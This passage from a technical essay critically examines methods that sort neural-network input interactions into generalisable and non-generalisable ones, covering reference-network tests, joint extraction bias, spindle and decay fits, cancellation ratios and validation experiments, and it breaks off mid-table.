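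A more serious difficulty is that the reference network may have solved the problem in another way. One classifier might recognise flamingos by plumage and beak, another by plumage and legs. Both combinations hold for new photographs, but each would fail the test because the other classifier doesn't use it. In the first version of their paper, He and colleagues write that there is "no clear boundary" between generalisable and non-generalisable interactions.

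They therefore tried several reference networks and counted an interaction as generalisable if it passed with any one of them. The paper shows how the sorted effects are distributed for different numbers of reference networks, but it does not recommend a number or establish whether an interaction that passes with only one of many reference networks is really generalisable.

Suppose each reference network independently has a 60% chance of learning a genuine pattern and a 10% chance of matching a meaningless one by accident.

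| Rule | Genuine interactions that pass | Meaningless interactions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reference network | 60% | 10% |
| At least one of five | 99% | 41% |
| At least three of five | 68% | 1% |
| All five | 8% | almost none |

Under He and colleagues' rule, adding reference networks can only increase the number of passes, both deserved and undeserved. A majority rule gives more deserved passes and fewer undeserved ones than a single reference network. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because reference networks trained on the same held-out samples will often make the same mistakes. Researchers could also report the share of reference networks in which an interaction passes, which would preserve differences that are lost in a yes-or-no result.

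Genuine patterns can also fail the test because extraction is ambiguous. In the previous section, a pure AND reading and a mixed reading explained the same two-variable network equally well. Suppose the target and the reference both have those scores, but the search finds the pure reading for one and the mixed reading for the other. Variable 2 alone then has an effect of 0.5 in the target and 0 in the reference, so this effect fails the test even though the networks behave identically.

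Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk with the joint extraction method of Chen and colleagues. For each interaction, the method takes the larger of its absolute effects in the two networks. It then adds these up over all interactions and looks for the readings that make the sum small. In the example, two pure AND readings give a sum of 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3. A pure and a mixed reading give 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 4, so the search prefers the matching pair. (The full method adds a smaller penalty on the total effect, which is the same for both pairs here.)

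Joint extraction removes some false disagreements but biases the result towards agreement, because when several readings fit the scores, it favours those in which the two networks look most alike. The 42.7% and 31.6% figures come from joint extraction, and separate extractions would probably have given lower ones. Li and colleagues use a version that also favours matching signs. Effects of +1 and +1 add 1 to the sum being minimised, while +1 and −1 add 2.

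Finally, noise affects higher-order effects more. If each score contains the same amount of independent noise, the typical error of an effect of order 6 is 5.7 times that of an effect of order 1. Both the target and the reference have such errors, so some of the fall from over 70% to 32.75% could come from noise, but the test does not measure how much.

### Why a meaningless interaction can pass

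Two networks can also agree by chance, most easily at low orders. Ten variables can form 420 possible AND and OR interactions of order 6. Suppose the reference network has salient effects for seven of the ten single variables and for 21 of the 420 interactions. If the target's effects were placed at random with random signs, 35% would pass at order 1 and 2.5% at order 6.

If these were the chance rates, the pass rate would be about twice chance at order 1 and about 13 times chance at order 6. The real chance rates may be quite different, but the example shows that the raw percentages can mislead. The pass rate at order 1 is high partly because there are so few single variables, and the lower rate at order 6 may still be strong evidence that some complex interactions are genuine.

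Positive effects can also match in sign more often by chance. The score measures confidence in the correct class, and training raises it in both networks, so positive effects may well be more common. If 60% of the reference network's salient effects are positive, a positive effect in the target has a 60% chance of matching in sign by accident, and a negative one has a 40% chance. This could explain part of the gap between 42.7% and 31.6%. Control experiments can measure how much agreement occurs by chance.

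Two networks can also agree on an interaction that has nothing to do with the task. Zhang and colleagues use two networks with the same architecture and mask both in the same way. If both networks lower their score when a block is missing from the middle of the picture, the resulting interaction can pass the test even though it reflects nothing they have learned about flamingos. Comparing results across several masking values would help identify such interactions.

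Splitting a dataset at random has a further weakness, because both halves come from the same collection. If near-identical photographs are in both halves, the two networks can independently memorise the same accidental pattern. A regularity specific to the collection, such as the green railing behind the zoo's flamingos, will also appear in both halves and pass the test. The results on Tiny-ImageNet therefore don't show whether interactions carry over under distribution shift, when the data come from a different source.

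To test for distribution shift, researchers could train one reference network on held-out photographs from the zoo and another on photographs taken in the wild. An interaction that passes the test with the first network but fails with the second probably depends on the zoo, while one that fails with both is more likely to be an accident of individual training samples. All the errors described above would still apply. The two networks should also have similar amounts of training data, because otherwise a failure might only mean that one network learned less.

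The most recent use of the test gives up the held-out data. Li and colleagues argue that for large models it is usually impossible to find out which samples were in the training data, and impractical to train a reference network from scratch. They therefore use existing models as references for each other, including pairs of language models and pairs of ImageNet classifiers with different architectures. They do the same with ResNet-56 and VGG-19, two small classifiers they trained themselves on CIFAR-10, although a proper held-out reference would have been feasible there.

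When both networks have trained on the same photographs, they can both learn the same wrong label or the same clump of reeds, and the resulting interaction will pass the test. Li and colleagues still call the interactions that pass "generalizable". They found that deleting a part the network could do without removed about 10% of these interactions' effect, while deleting a part whose removal clearly raised the test loss removed about 35%. This suggests that shared interactions are useful, but it doesn't test whether each one would carry over to unseen data.

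## Testing whether several networks share an interaction

For large language models, researchers usually have to check whether existing models agree instead of testing on held-out data. Interactions suit this comparison because they refer to parts of the input, not parts of the network. BERT-base represents each token with 768 numbers and BERT-large with 1,024, so their internal values don't correspond one to one. But both models can take the same sentence as input with the same words masked, each using its own mask embedding, and the joint effect of two words is a single number in either model.

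Chen and colleagues count an interaction as generalisable if it is salient in all m networks being compared. They score each network by the fraction of its salient interactions that are generalisable. The definition ignores signs, so an interaction can qualify even if it raises one network's output and lowers another's. Zhang and colleagues and Lou and colleagues later required matching signs as well.

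### Extracting from all the networks at once

Separate extractions overlapped by only 10.9% to 20.9% even when Chen and colleagues ran both on the same BERT model. Their joint method therefore chooses γ for all the networks together. With I⁽ⁱ⁾(S) for the effect of S in network i, the search minimises

L = Σ maxᵢ |I_and⁽ⁱ⁾(S)| + Σ maxᵢ |I_or⁽ⁱ⁾(S)|

where both sums run over all sets S. In a table with one row per interaction and one column per network, only the largest absolute effect in each row counts.

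This penalises an interaction found in one network more than one found in all. If three networks each have an effect of 1 on the same pair of words, that pair's row adds 1 to L. If each network has its effect on a different pair, the three rows add 3 in total. Once one network has an effect in a row, the others can have effects up to the same size in that row without increasing L.

The free effects create a problem of their own, which Chen and colleagues call redundancy. Take two networks with two input variables. Network A has a score of 0 with nothing visible, 1 with either variable and 3 with both. Network B has a score of 0 with nothing visible and 1 in every other case. Both pairs of readings below reproduce all the scores:

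| | Effects in A | Effects in B | Sum of row maxima | Sum of all absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | variable 1: +1, variable 2: +1, AND pair: +1 | variable 1: +1, variable 2: +1, AND pair: −1 | 3 | 6 |
| Concise | AND pair: +2, OR pair: +1 | OR pair: +1 | 3 | 4 |

A single OR effect is enough to explain B, but the row maxima give no reason to prefer it to a reading with three effects. The AND pair in the redundant readings has opposite signs, but this doesn't affect L, which uses absolute sizes. With ten variables, there are far more free effects, and the search can lower L by shifting part of a strong effect onto many weaker ones.

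A second penalty fixes this. It equals α times the sum of all absolute effects in all networks, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, the redundant readings have a total penalty of 3 + 3 = 6 and the concise ones 3 + 2 = 5, so the search now picks the concise ones.

However, this penalty also weakens the preference for shared interactions. With two networks, an effect of 1 in only one of them adds 1 + α to the loss. The same effect in both adds 1 + 2α, or 0.5 + α per network. Per network, an unshared effect therefore adds twice as much as a shared one at α = 0, but only a third more at α = 1. Chen and colleagues tried six values of α on the two BERT models and found that the proportion of shared interactions fell as α rose, while sparsity barely changed. The measured agreement between two networks thus depends partly on the choice of α, which is not a property of either network.

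The method also favours agreement by restricting how much γ can differ between networks. It splits γ into a part common to all the networks and a part specific to each, and limits the specific part to half the average difference between the scores of full and fully masked inputs. This assumes that well-trained networks divide their scores between AND and OR in similar ways.

### The 2024 experiments

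Chen and colleagues applied the method to three pairs of networks, with eight to ten variables per input:

| Networks | Task | Dataset | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base and BERT-large | judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive | SST-2 | 45 seconds |
| LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, two language models | predict the word after the first 30 or so words of a passage | SQuAD | 47 seconds |
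| ResNet-20 and VGG-16, two image classifiers | tell the digit 3 from other digits | MNIST | 27 seconds |

Joint extraction found a higher proportion of shared interactions than separate extraction in all three tasks, and low-order interactions were shared more often than high-order ones. For one sentence from a review of the horror film *The Ring*, separate extraction found that 16 of the 50 strongest interactions in each BERT model were shared, while joint extraction found 25.

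Whether 16 out of 50 is a large overlap depends on the orders of the interactions. Ten variables allow 2,046 AND and OR interactions, and two random selections of 50 would share about one. If both models used only single words and pairs, there would be 110 interactions to choose from, and two random selections of 50 would share about 23. The strongest interactions in this sentence include some of high order, so the overlap expected by chance is somewhere between one and 23.

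The language models shared more interactions than the two BERT models, as did another pair, LLaMA and Aquila-7B. Chen and colleagues suggest that small models are less able to discard interactions they learned by mistake. Because the two digit classifiers were similar, they also suggest that a task may have a set of "ultimate interactions" on which good networks converge. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two classifiers that learned a yes-or-no task from the same dataset and both solved it with 100% accuracy.

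### Newer language models

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The two DeepSeek models are versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model, so the models in each pair come from different families. In both pairs, interactions of orders 1 and 2 had the highest proportion of shared effects. Zhang and colleagues drew no strong conclusions about orders 8 to 10, where there were very few interactions.

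Their choice of output probably raises the agreement. They scored the word to which both models gave the highest probability, which excludes every prompt where the models predict different next words. If both models are confident of the same word, each must have positive effects that add up to a high score, and some of these effects are likely to coincide. Scoring the actual next word in the text, whether or not the models predict it, would show how much of the agreement depends on this selection.

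Lou and colleagues tested more models, 15 in all, from BERT-Large and the first LLaMA to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They used financial texts and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Shared interactions dominated on some prompts and non-shared ones on others. On average, the shared interactions were few but accounted for most of the score, and the more advanced models had more of them in common.

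Lou and colleagues read this as a sign that advanced models may be converging on the same patterns. But the newer models differ from the older ones in size, training method and training text, so the comparison does not show which of these produces the agreement. All the models are also small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in the strongest models.

### Does the method create the agreement?

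Networks A and B show how strongly joint extraction can favour agreement. The full joint method selects the concise readings, in which A shares one of its two interactions with B. If researchers extract interactions from each network separately, B still has its single OR effect. But the search may equally well give A the three AND effects, because their total is also 3, and then the two networks share no interactions.

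Real inputs leave much more room for this. With ten variables, each network has 2,046 effects but only 1,024 scores to determine them, so about a thousand numbers remain free. The effects must still reproduce every score, which limits how much agreement the search can create, but the free numbers leave many ways to make two networks look more similar.

The film review gives some idea of the size of the bias. Separate extraction found 16 shared interactions, so the joint loss is not responsible for most of the 25 found by joint extraction. The other nine could be real agreement that separate extraction missed, or a product of the loss. This result comes from only one sentence, and the newer comparison doesn't settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2024 method for extracting shared interactions, which suggests that they used joint extraction, and they give no figures for separate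 extraction of the same pairs. Lou and colleagues also base their extraction on the 2024 paper, but they define sharing by comparing two finished sets of interactions, and either procedure could produce those sets.

Reporting both numbers would help, with separate extraction as a cautious estimate and joint extraction as a generous one. Researchers could also run the joint method on a trained network and one with random parameters. These networks have nothing to share, so any agreement between them would come from the method itself.

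Another option is to use AND effects alone. Without an OR part there is no γ to adjust, so each network has exactly one set of effects, and no loss can make the sets more similar across networks. Chen and colleagues compared this with the joint method and found less sharing. Part of the difference may come from the restriction to AND, which turns B's single OR effect into three AND effects and amplifies noise at high orders.

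In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) extracted the interactions from each model separately and then matched them, which avoids the bias of the joint loss. But they fine-tuned both models on the same dataset, so both could have memorised the same examples.

### Memorising the same text

The same concern applies to language models in general, since they share much of their training text. If dozens of websites copy a wrong birth year, two models can both learn it. The interaction between the person's name and the word "born" then raises the score for the wrong year in both models, so it passes the test, although it would be useless on a text that gives the right year.

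Several of the experiments used prompts that the models may well have seen during training. The SQuAD passages and WikiText both come from Wikipedia, a standard part of the training text for language models. When LLaMA and OPT-1.3B both predict the next word of a Wikipedia passage, the test gives the same result whether they are using the same grammar and knowledge or both recalling the passage.

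Some of what a model memorises is still useful. A model that has memorised a proverb can complete it in any new text that quotes it, so the interaction behind it generalises in the everyday sense. Memorisation is harmful when the memorised words lead to a wrong prediction elsewhere or never recur.

Training two models on the same text is also not enough to make them share interactions. BERT-base and BERT-large learned from the same general text, and Chen and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same film reviews, but their interactions had less in common than those of the pairs of larger language models. However, larger models tend to memorise more of their training text, so memorisation could explain part of the greater agreement among them, and perhaps part of the trend that Lou and colleagues found among advanced models.

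Prompts written after the developers of both models finished collecting training data can help test whether shared interactions come from shared memorisation. If two models share far more interactions on old Wikipedia articles than on new ones about similar subjects, shared memorisation is a likely reason. Researchers could also change the names and dates in a familiar passage and check which interactions remain in both models. An interaction that disappears when "1912" becomes "1913" probably comes from memorising the passage, while one that remains is more likely to reflect something the models can use on other texts.

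## Sorting by complexity and cancellation, without a second network

The tests so far all need something to compare against: new samples, a reference network trained on held-out data, or another language model. In February 2025, Cheng and colleagues proposed a method that uses only the target network's own interactions. They add up the effects at each order and split the resulting curve into a generalisable and a non-generalisable part. The totals are

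A⁺(m) = sum of all positive effects of order m

A⁻(m) = sum of the absolute sizes of all negative effects of order m

with AND and OR interactions counted together. According to Cheng and colleagues, generalisable effects have a decay shape, largest at the lowest orders and smaller at higher ones. Non-generalisable effects have a spindle shape, with little at the lowest and highest orders and most in the middle.

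The method builds on the finding in earlier sections that high-order interactions transfer less often. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* also reports that the overlap between training and test effects fell as order increased in three image classifiers and a small BERT model. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) picked the training images about which a trained network was least confident, relabelled each one as the second-best class, and trained networks on the altered data. These networks used interactions of much higher order on the relabelled images than on the others.

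The images with wrong labels were also the hardest ones, so this experiment doesn't show whether the wrong labels or the difficulty caused the result. An unusual photograph may need a complicated rule even if its label is right. Comparing the mislabelled images with equally hard images that kept their correct labels would separate the two effects.

### Why noise forms a spindle

The spindle comes from counting sets. Zhang and colleagues consider a network with random parameters and assume that every interaction effect is independent noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Half the effects are positive, and the average absolute size is σ · √(2/π), so each interaction contributes on average

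σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

to the positive total, and the same amount to the negative one. (The paper prints √(σ/2π), which is correct only for σ = 1, but the slip doesn't affect the shape.) With n variables there are C(n, m) sets of m variables, so both totals at order m are proportional to C(n, m). For ten variables these numbers are 10, 45, 120, 210, 252, 210, 120, 45, 10 and 1. Orders 4 to 6 therefore hold about 66% of the total.

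The result needs neither independence nor a normal distribution, because averages add up in any case. It does need the noise to have the same average size at every order, and this assumption is doubtful. Noise in the scores, as the section on extraction explained, affects high-order effects more. Its typical size grows by a factor of 1.41 with each order, which changes the spindle:

| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
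|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total, equal noise | 1% | 4% | 12% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 12% | 4% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of total, growing noise | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 12% | 21% | 25% | 20% | 11% | 3% | 0.5% |

The peak moves from order 5 to order 6, and the share of orders 7 to 10 doubles from 17% to 35%.

Cheng and colleagues keep the assumption of equal noise but make the curve more flexible. In a trained network not all variables interact with one another, so they replace n with a smaller effective number αn:

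A_spindle(m) = β · Γ(αn + 1) / (Γ(m + 1) · Γ(αn − m + 1))

Here β sets the height of the curve and α sets its position. The gamma function Γ extends factorials to non-integers. For whole k, Γ(k) = (k − 1)!, which Cheng and colleagues misprint as (k + 1)!. With the correct identity, the formula reduces to β · C(n, m) when α = 1. When n = 10 and α = 0.8, the curve is proportional to the number of sets of each size that can be drawn from eight variables (8, 28, 56, 70, 56, 28, 8, 1), and it peaks at order 4. The formula is the same for positive and negative effects, so the model assumes that noise cancels almost completely at every order.

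The proof covers random networks, but the method applies the spindle to what a trained network has memorised. Cheng and colleagues argue that a feature learned for a handful of training samples acts like random noise on all other samples. This is plausible for those other samples, but not for the memorised ones. If an interaction between beak and reeds helps the network fit two training photographs, it has to raise the score of the correct class on those two, so positive effects should outweigh negative ones there. Cheng and colleagues extracted their interactions from 50 test samples per network, so their spindle may describe the side effects of memorisation on other inputs and miss the memorised interactions.

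### Why training noise favours low orders

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present the decay model in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*. They treat training as a regression problem. Given a fully trained network with effects w*, they look for the effects w that would best fit its scores if noise in the parameters made every interaction unreliable.

Each AND interaction has a trigger, which is 1 when all its variables are visible and 0 otherwise. Ren and colleagues add random noise to each trigger, with variance 2^m · σ² for an interaction of order m. A network that relies heavily on a noisy trigger makes large errors, so the best effects are smaller than w*, especially at high orders.

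A single interaction is enough to show the mechanism. At order m, it is active in one out of 2^m masked inputs. If the network uses the effect w instead of w*, its average squared error is

(w* − w)² / 2^m + w² · 2^m · σ²

The first term is the cost of using too small an effect, and the second is the cost of the noise. The error is smallest at

w = w* / (1 + 4^m · σ²)

With σ² = 0.001, the best effect is 99.6% of the original at order 1, 80% at order 4, 49% at order 5, 20% at order 6 and 1.5% at order 8.

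With many interactions, the solution takes the form w = M · w*, where

M = (JᵀJ + 2ⁿ · diag(c))⁻¹ · JᵀJ

The matrix J has one row for each masked input and one column for each interaction, and its entries are the noiseless triggers. The vector c lists the noise variances. Noise makes M shrink high-order effects most and shift part of what they lose to smaller sets of the same variables, because these are active whenever the larger set is. M leaves all effects unchanged if there is no noise.

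Cheng and colleagues use the shrunken effects as their model of what generalises. They compute M at a noise level δ, apply it to the interactions of the fully trained network, and add up the results at each order:

A_decay⁺(m) = g · (sum of the positive shrunken effects of order m)

The negative curve is built in the same way, and g sets the height of both. (The paper calls this factor γ, but it has nothing to do with the γ(T) used in extraction.)

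The decay curve is therefore a scaled-down version of the network's own interactions, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge are probably overfitted. A genuine interaction of order 7 shrinks as much as a memorised one of the same size, because M depends only on the sets of variables and the noise level, not on held-out data. The method assumes that high-order effects generalise poorly and can't detect any that generalise well.

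The model also makes inconsistent assumptions about noise in its two halves. The noise is the same size at every order in the spindle, but its variance doubles with each order in M.

### Splitting a measured distribution

The final step is a least-squares fit. Cheng and colleagues look for the values of α, β, δ and g that minimise

Σ (A⁺(m) − A_decay⁺(m) − A_spindle(m))² + (A⁻(m) − A_decay⁻(m) − A_spindle(m))²

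where the sum runs over all orders m. With ten variables, this fits twenty measured totals with four parameters.

Suppose the decay part of the positive effects is 8 at order 1 and halves with each order, while the spindle part is 0.01 times the number of sets. The totals for the first six orders would then be:

| Order | Decay part | Spindle part | Measured total | Spindle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
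| 1 | 8 | 0.10 | 8.10 | 1% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.45 | 4.45 | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.20 | 3.20 | 38% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.10 | 3.10 | 68% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.52 | 3.02 | 83% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.10 | 2.35 | 89% |

The measured total falls at every order and shows no spindle hump. The fitted hump therefore depends on how slowly the total falls between orders 3 and 5. A decay curve with more weight at these orders would make the fitted spindle smaller.

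Cheng and colleagues report small errors when they fit the model to three image classifiers and a BERT model. A good fit shows that the two curves add up to the measured distribution, but not that the interactions in the decay part transfer to new data. They relied on experiments in which they injected noise or followed a network through training, and did not compare their split with a reference network's results.

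At order 3 in the table, the fit attributes 38% of the positive effect to noise, but it doesn't identify which interactions make up that 38%. Cheng and colleagues describe their result as a general trend and say they cannot guarantee that every interaction in the decay part generalises or that every interaction in the spindle part fails to.

Using the trend to classify single interactions would cause many errors. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with two halves of a training set, discarding every order-6 interaction would have lost the third of that order's effect that passed the reference test. Keeping every order-1 interaction would have retained effects that failed the test, which made up to 30% of that order's total.

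A cut-off can still be useful for describing a whole network. Li and colleagues call orders 1 to 3 low and all others high, because most of the interactions that passed their test were of those three orders. When accuracy began to fall in their pruning experiment, the network had lost most of its high-order effect but kept about 82% of its low-order effect.

### The cancellation ratio

Noise produces positive and negative effects in roughly equal amounts, so cancellation could be a second sign of poor generalisation. Li and colleagues measure it with a ratio:

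κ = 1 − |sum of the effects| / (sum of their absolute sizes)

The cancellation ratio is 0 when all effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. Effects of +1, +1, −0.9 and −0.9 sum to 0.2, and their absolute values sum to 3.8, so their cancellation ratio is 1 − 0.2/3.8, or about 0.95.

Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose high interaction order and strong cancellation as two signs that a network may generalise poorly on a particular input. They note that the network's confidence cannot replace these signs. A high score can be the difference between large opposing effects, while a modest score can rest on a few simple interactions that transfer well.

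*Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* applies the two signs, complexity and cancellation, to whole images. Images with a high training loss usually had many high-order effects that cancelled each other out, while easy images had mostly low-order ones. Some high-loss images had only a few interactions of any kind, so their low scores came from a lack of evidence rather than cancellation. In language models, Lou and colleagues found strong cancellation among the interactions that less advanced models did not share with other models.

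In the pruning experiment, the interactions that disappeared while accuracy was steady had a cancellation ratio of 0.96, compared with 0.75 for those that disappeared as accuracy collapsed. Li and colleagues conclude that the network first lost noise and then useful interactions.

Part of this difference follows from arithmetic. If a network's scores barely change, the effects it lost must either cancel each other out or be offset by changes in other effects. Scores usually stay steady when accuracy does, but not always. A high ratio during this phase therefore shows that the lost interactions had little combined effect on these inputs, but not that each one was noise.

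The ratio also rises with the number of effects, because effects with random signs cancel more completely in a larger group. For independent noise, the ratio averages about 0.7 with ten effects and 0.9 with 100. Comparisons are fairest between groups of similar size.

When the ratio covers all the interactions on one input, it depends directly on the score. The effects then add up to the difference between the score of the full input and that of the fully masked one, so

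κ = 1 − |v(x) − v(masked x)| / (sum of the absolute sizes of all effects)

If these two scores are equal, the ratio is 1 whatever the interactions are. For example, a review that praises the acting and condemns the script could leave a sentiment classifier at its starting score because strong positive and negative effects cancel. The ratio would be high because the review is mixed, even though both sets of effects could transfer perfectly to other reviews.

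The ratio also depends on the decomposition. The two-variable network from the first section has AND effects of 1, 0.5 and 1.5, which give a ratio of 0, and OR effects of 2.5, 2 and −1.5, which give 0.5. Because the difference between the two scores is fixed, a search for the smallest total effect is also a search for the lowest cancellation ratio. A high ratio is therefore more informative if it remains after a thorough search, because then no exact decomposition has less cancellation, than if it comes from an arbitrary decomposition.

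### When the correct rule has a high order

Some useful patterns involve many variables. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "raining cats and dogs", where the four words together mean heavy rain. With one variable per word, this interaction has order 4, which is high by Li and colleagues' cut-off, yet it would help in any text that contains the idiom. Conversely, a memorised interaction can have order 1, for example if it comes from a smudge that fills one patch of one training photograph.

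Parity, the earlier example of a function without sparse AND effects, is a more extreme test. Suppose a network has learned perfectly to decide whether a row of ten bits contains an even number of ones, and its score is +1 for "even" and −1 for "odd". If the bits are random, any nine of them give no information about the answer, so a correct rule must use all ten. If the row is all ones and masking a bit sets it to 0, the score alternates between +1 and −1 with each additional bit that is unmasked.

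With only two bits, the scores are +1 with neither visible, −1 with one and +1 with both. The AND effects are −2 for each bit and +4 for the pair. With ten bits, every AND effect of order m has a size of 2^m, and the totals at each order are

20, 180, 960, 3,360, 8,064, 13,440, 15,360, 11,520, 5,120 and 1,024.

This is a spindle with its peak at order 7. The score is the same with all bits visible as with none, so the effects sum to zero and the cancellation ratio is exactly 1.

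Including OR effects makes the totals smaller but doesn't remove the problem. For two bits, an OR effect of −2 and an AND effect of +2 on the pair reproduce all the scores, with a total of 4 instead of 8. For ten bits, the order-10 effects still total at least 1,024 in any exact decomposition, and the cancellation ratio stays at 1. Swapping visible and masked bits leaves every score unchanged, so at least one decomposition with the smallest total pairs every AND effect with an OR effect of equal size and opposite sign. Its positive and negative effects match at every order, as the spindle model predicts for noise.

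This network would appear to have learned only noise if we judged it by order and cancellation, although it gives the right answer for every possible row. Comparing it with a reference network would lead to the correct conclusion. A reference network that learned the same rule from other rows of bits would have the same scores on every masked input, so joint extraction could match all the interactions.

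Suppose instead that a masked bit has the value 0.5 and the network's score is 0 whenever any bit is masked. The network then has a single AND interaction of order 10. This interaction still looks like noise judging by its order, but no longer by its cancellation ratio, which is 0.

These calculations describe an ideal network, and a real network trained on parity might respond differently to masked bits. Cheng and colleagues tested their method on photographs, handwritten digits and film reviews, where a few parts of the input are often enough to get the right answer. Checking a long sum or the brackets in a computer program is closer to parity, because changing one symbol can change the answer. On such tasks, a large spindle could be a sign that the network has learned the rule.

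## Checking that the sorting is right

Researchers can label an interaction as generalisable or not by its order, its cancellation with other interactions or its agreement with a reference network. Any of these criteria can mislead, so the labels need checking. A useful check tests a prediction that could turn out to be false, about something that researchers didn't use to assign the labels. For example, they could test whether the interactions that passed the reference test push towards the right answer on photographs that neither network has seen. Showing that the target network and its reference agree on those interactions would prove little, because the interactions were selected for that agreement.

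### Adding noise on purpose

Cheng and colleagues took well-trained image classifiers and disturbed them in ways that should add only non-generalisable interactions. In one experiment, they added normally distributed noise to a network's parameters. In another, they left the network alone and altered the photograph with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, depending on how that pixel affects the score. They extracted the interactions before and after, and computed the change in each effect:

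ΔI(S) = I(S) − I_noise(S)

Cheng and colleagues did this for classifiers of handwritten digits, small photographs and birds. Each time, the changes formed a spindle over the orders, and stronger noise made the spindle larger. They then used the fit from the previous section to split the disturbed networks' effects into a spindle part and a decay part. The spindle part grew with the noise, while the decay part hardly changed.

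The fit therefore responds to noise, but this was almost inevitable because the spindle formula assumes random effects, which random noise produces. The steadiness of the decay part is also weak evidence that the sorting is right, because this part would stay steady even if it included memorised interactions. It is largest at orders 1 and 2, which contain few of the possible sets of variables. If noise of equal size affects every interaction among ten variables, these two orders receive only about 5% of it.

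The differences also don't distinguish interactions that the noise added from those it removed. If a genuine interaction with an effect of +1 disappears, ΔI is +1, and Cheng and colleagues count this as a newly emerged positive effect.

The altered photographs raise another problem. The fitted spindle has the same height for positive and negative effects, so it adds nothing to the score. If the decay part hardly moves either, the fitted score stays where it was. Yet the purpose of an adversarial perturbation is to change the score. Suppose it lowers the score from 3 to −3 and leaves the fully masked score alone. The effects must then account for a drop of 6, and the fit can only put this drop into its error. With ten orders and two curves, an error of 0.3 at each point is enough to hide it. The fit can look excellent and still miss the change that made the classifier wrong. (As printed, the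 formula in the paper adds the sign of the gradient, which would raise the score of the correct class. An attack subtracts it. The score should move in either case.)

Injected noise probably does not resemble overfitting. Overfitting lowers the training loss and widens the gap between training and test loss, whereas random noise in the parameters of a well-trained network usually raises both losses. Parameter noise also affects every input. According to *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, overfitting produces complex, cancelling interactions on only a few training samples, and the network continues to use simple ones on the rest. Noise also adds no generalisable features, but Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that networks learn these alongside overfitted features late in training, while test accuracy is still rising.

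Cheng and colleagues have some evidence from real overfitting. They trained three image classifiers and a BERT model past the point where the loss gap opened, and the changes in the totals at each order from before that point also formed a spindle. This is better evidence than the injected noise, although complex rules that hold for the task would also add to the middle orders.

Cheng and colleagues randomly reset the labels of 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and 5% in the bird dataset to make the overfitting stronger. A network can only fit a random label by memorising it, so these images could be used to test the split directly. If the split is right, the spindle part should be larger on them than on images with their original labels. Cheng and colleagues did not make this comparison because they extracted interactions from test samples.

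### Taking interactions out of the sum

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, the first version of their paper on three-phase dynamics, checked the labels from the reference test by deleting effects. For each input x they computed

ṽ(x) = v(x) − (sum of the non-generalisable effects on x)

and turned the new score back into a probability and a loss. They did this for five image classifiers and four language models, on training and test samples.

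The loss gap shrank considerably, almost entirely because the training loss rose, while the test loss barely moved. He and colleagues conclude that non-generalisable interactions are the "direct cause" of the gap. The draft plots the losses but doesn't give the numbers in the text. It is also inconsistent about which models they tested, because it lists a Llama model with 8 billion parameters but says in its conclusion that models above 1 billion remain untested.

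The result fits the idea that memorised interactions help only on the samples they came from. It also shows that deleting them doesn't improve a network. Scores on new samples were no better after the deletion, and the gap closed only because scores on training samples got worse.

A smaller gap is weak evidence for the labels, because removing enough interactions of any kind will shrink it. If we remove all of them, every input gets the score of a fully masked input, and the training and test losses become about equal. A partial removal can have a similar effect. Suppose a classifier gives every training photograph a score of 6, and gives test photographs a score of 4 in 80% of cases and −4 in the rest:

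| | Training loss | Test loss | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All effects | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Every effect halved | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Halving the effects removes about two fifths of the gap without any sorting. The test loss falls in this example, whereas He and colleagues found it almost unchanged, so halving doesn't reproduce their result exactly. To find out whether the labels matter, they could compare their removal with a random removal of effects that have the same orders and absolute sizes. The random removal should not also match their signs. On a single input, deleting an effect of +1 lowers the score by 1 whatever its label, so a comparison that also matched signs would show no difference.

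A more serious problem is that the reference network was trained on the test samples, including their labels. For example, a target network that has learned nothing useful about a certain test photograph might have ten effects of +0.5 and ten of −0.5, which gives a score of 0 and a loss of 0.69. The reference network was trained on this photograph, so most of its effects favour the correct class. If it has salient effects for half of the twenty sets, and 80% of these are positive, then four of the target's positive effects pass the test but only one of its negative effects does. Removing the effects that fail raises the target's score to 4 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5 and lowers its loss to 0.20.

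The target appears to have improved because the sorting leaked the answer into it. In the actual experiment, this kind of leak could have kept the test loss steady even if the target lost useful interactions. Splitting the data into three sets would prevent the leak, with one set for training the target, one for training the reference, and one for measuring the test loss.

Even a clean version would support "direct cause" only in an arithmetic sense, because He and colleagues subtracted terms from a sum without changing the network. The subtraction shows which terms the score contains, but not what the network would have done if it had never learned those interactions. It might have fitted the same training samples with other interactions and ended up with the same gap.

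### Deleting parameters

The pruning experiment by Li and colleagues changed the network itself. They used DepGraph, a method that removes parameters in connected groups, on two small classifiers and did not retrain them afterwards. They counted an interaction as preserved if it was salient with the same sign before and after pruning. The table shows the state at the end of each phase:

| | Parameters removed, ResNet-56 | Parameters removed, VGG-19 | Accuracy | Low-order effect preserved | High-order effect preserved |
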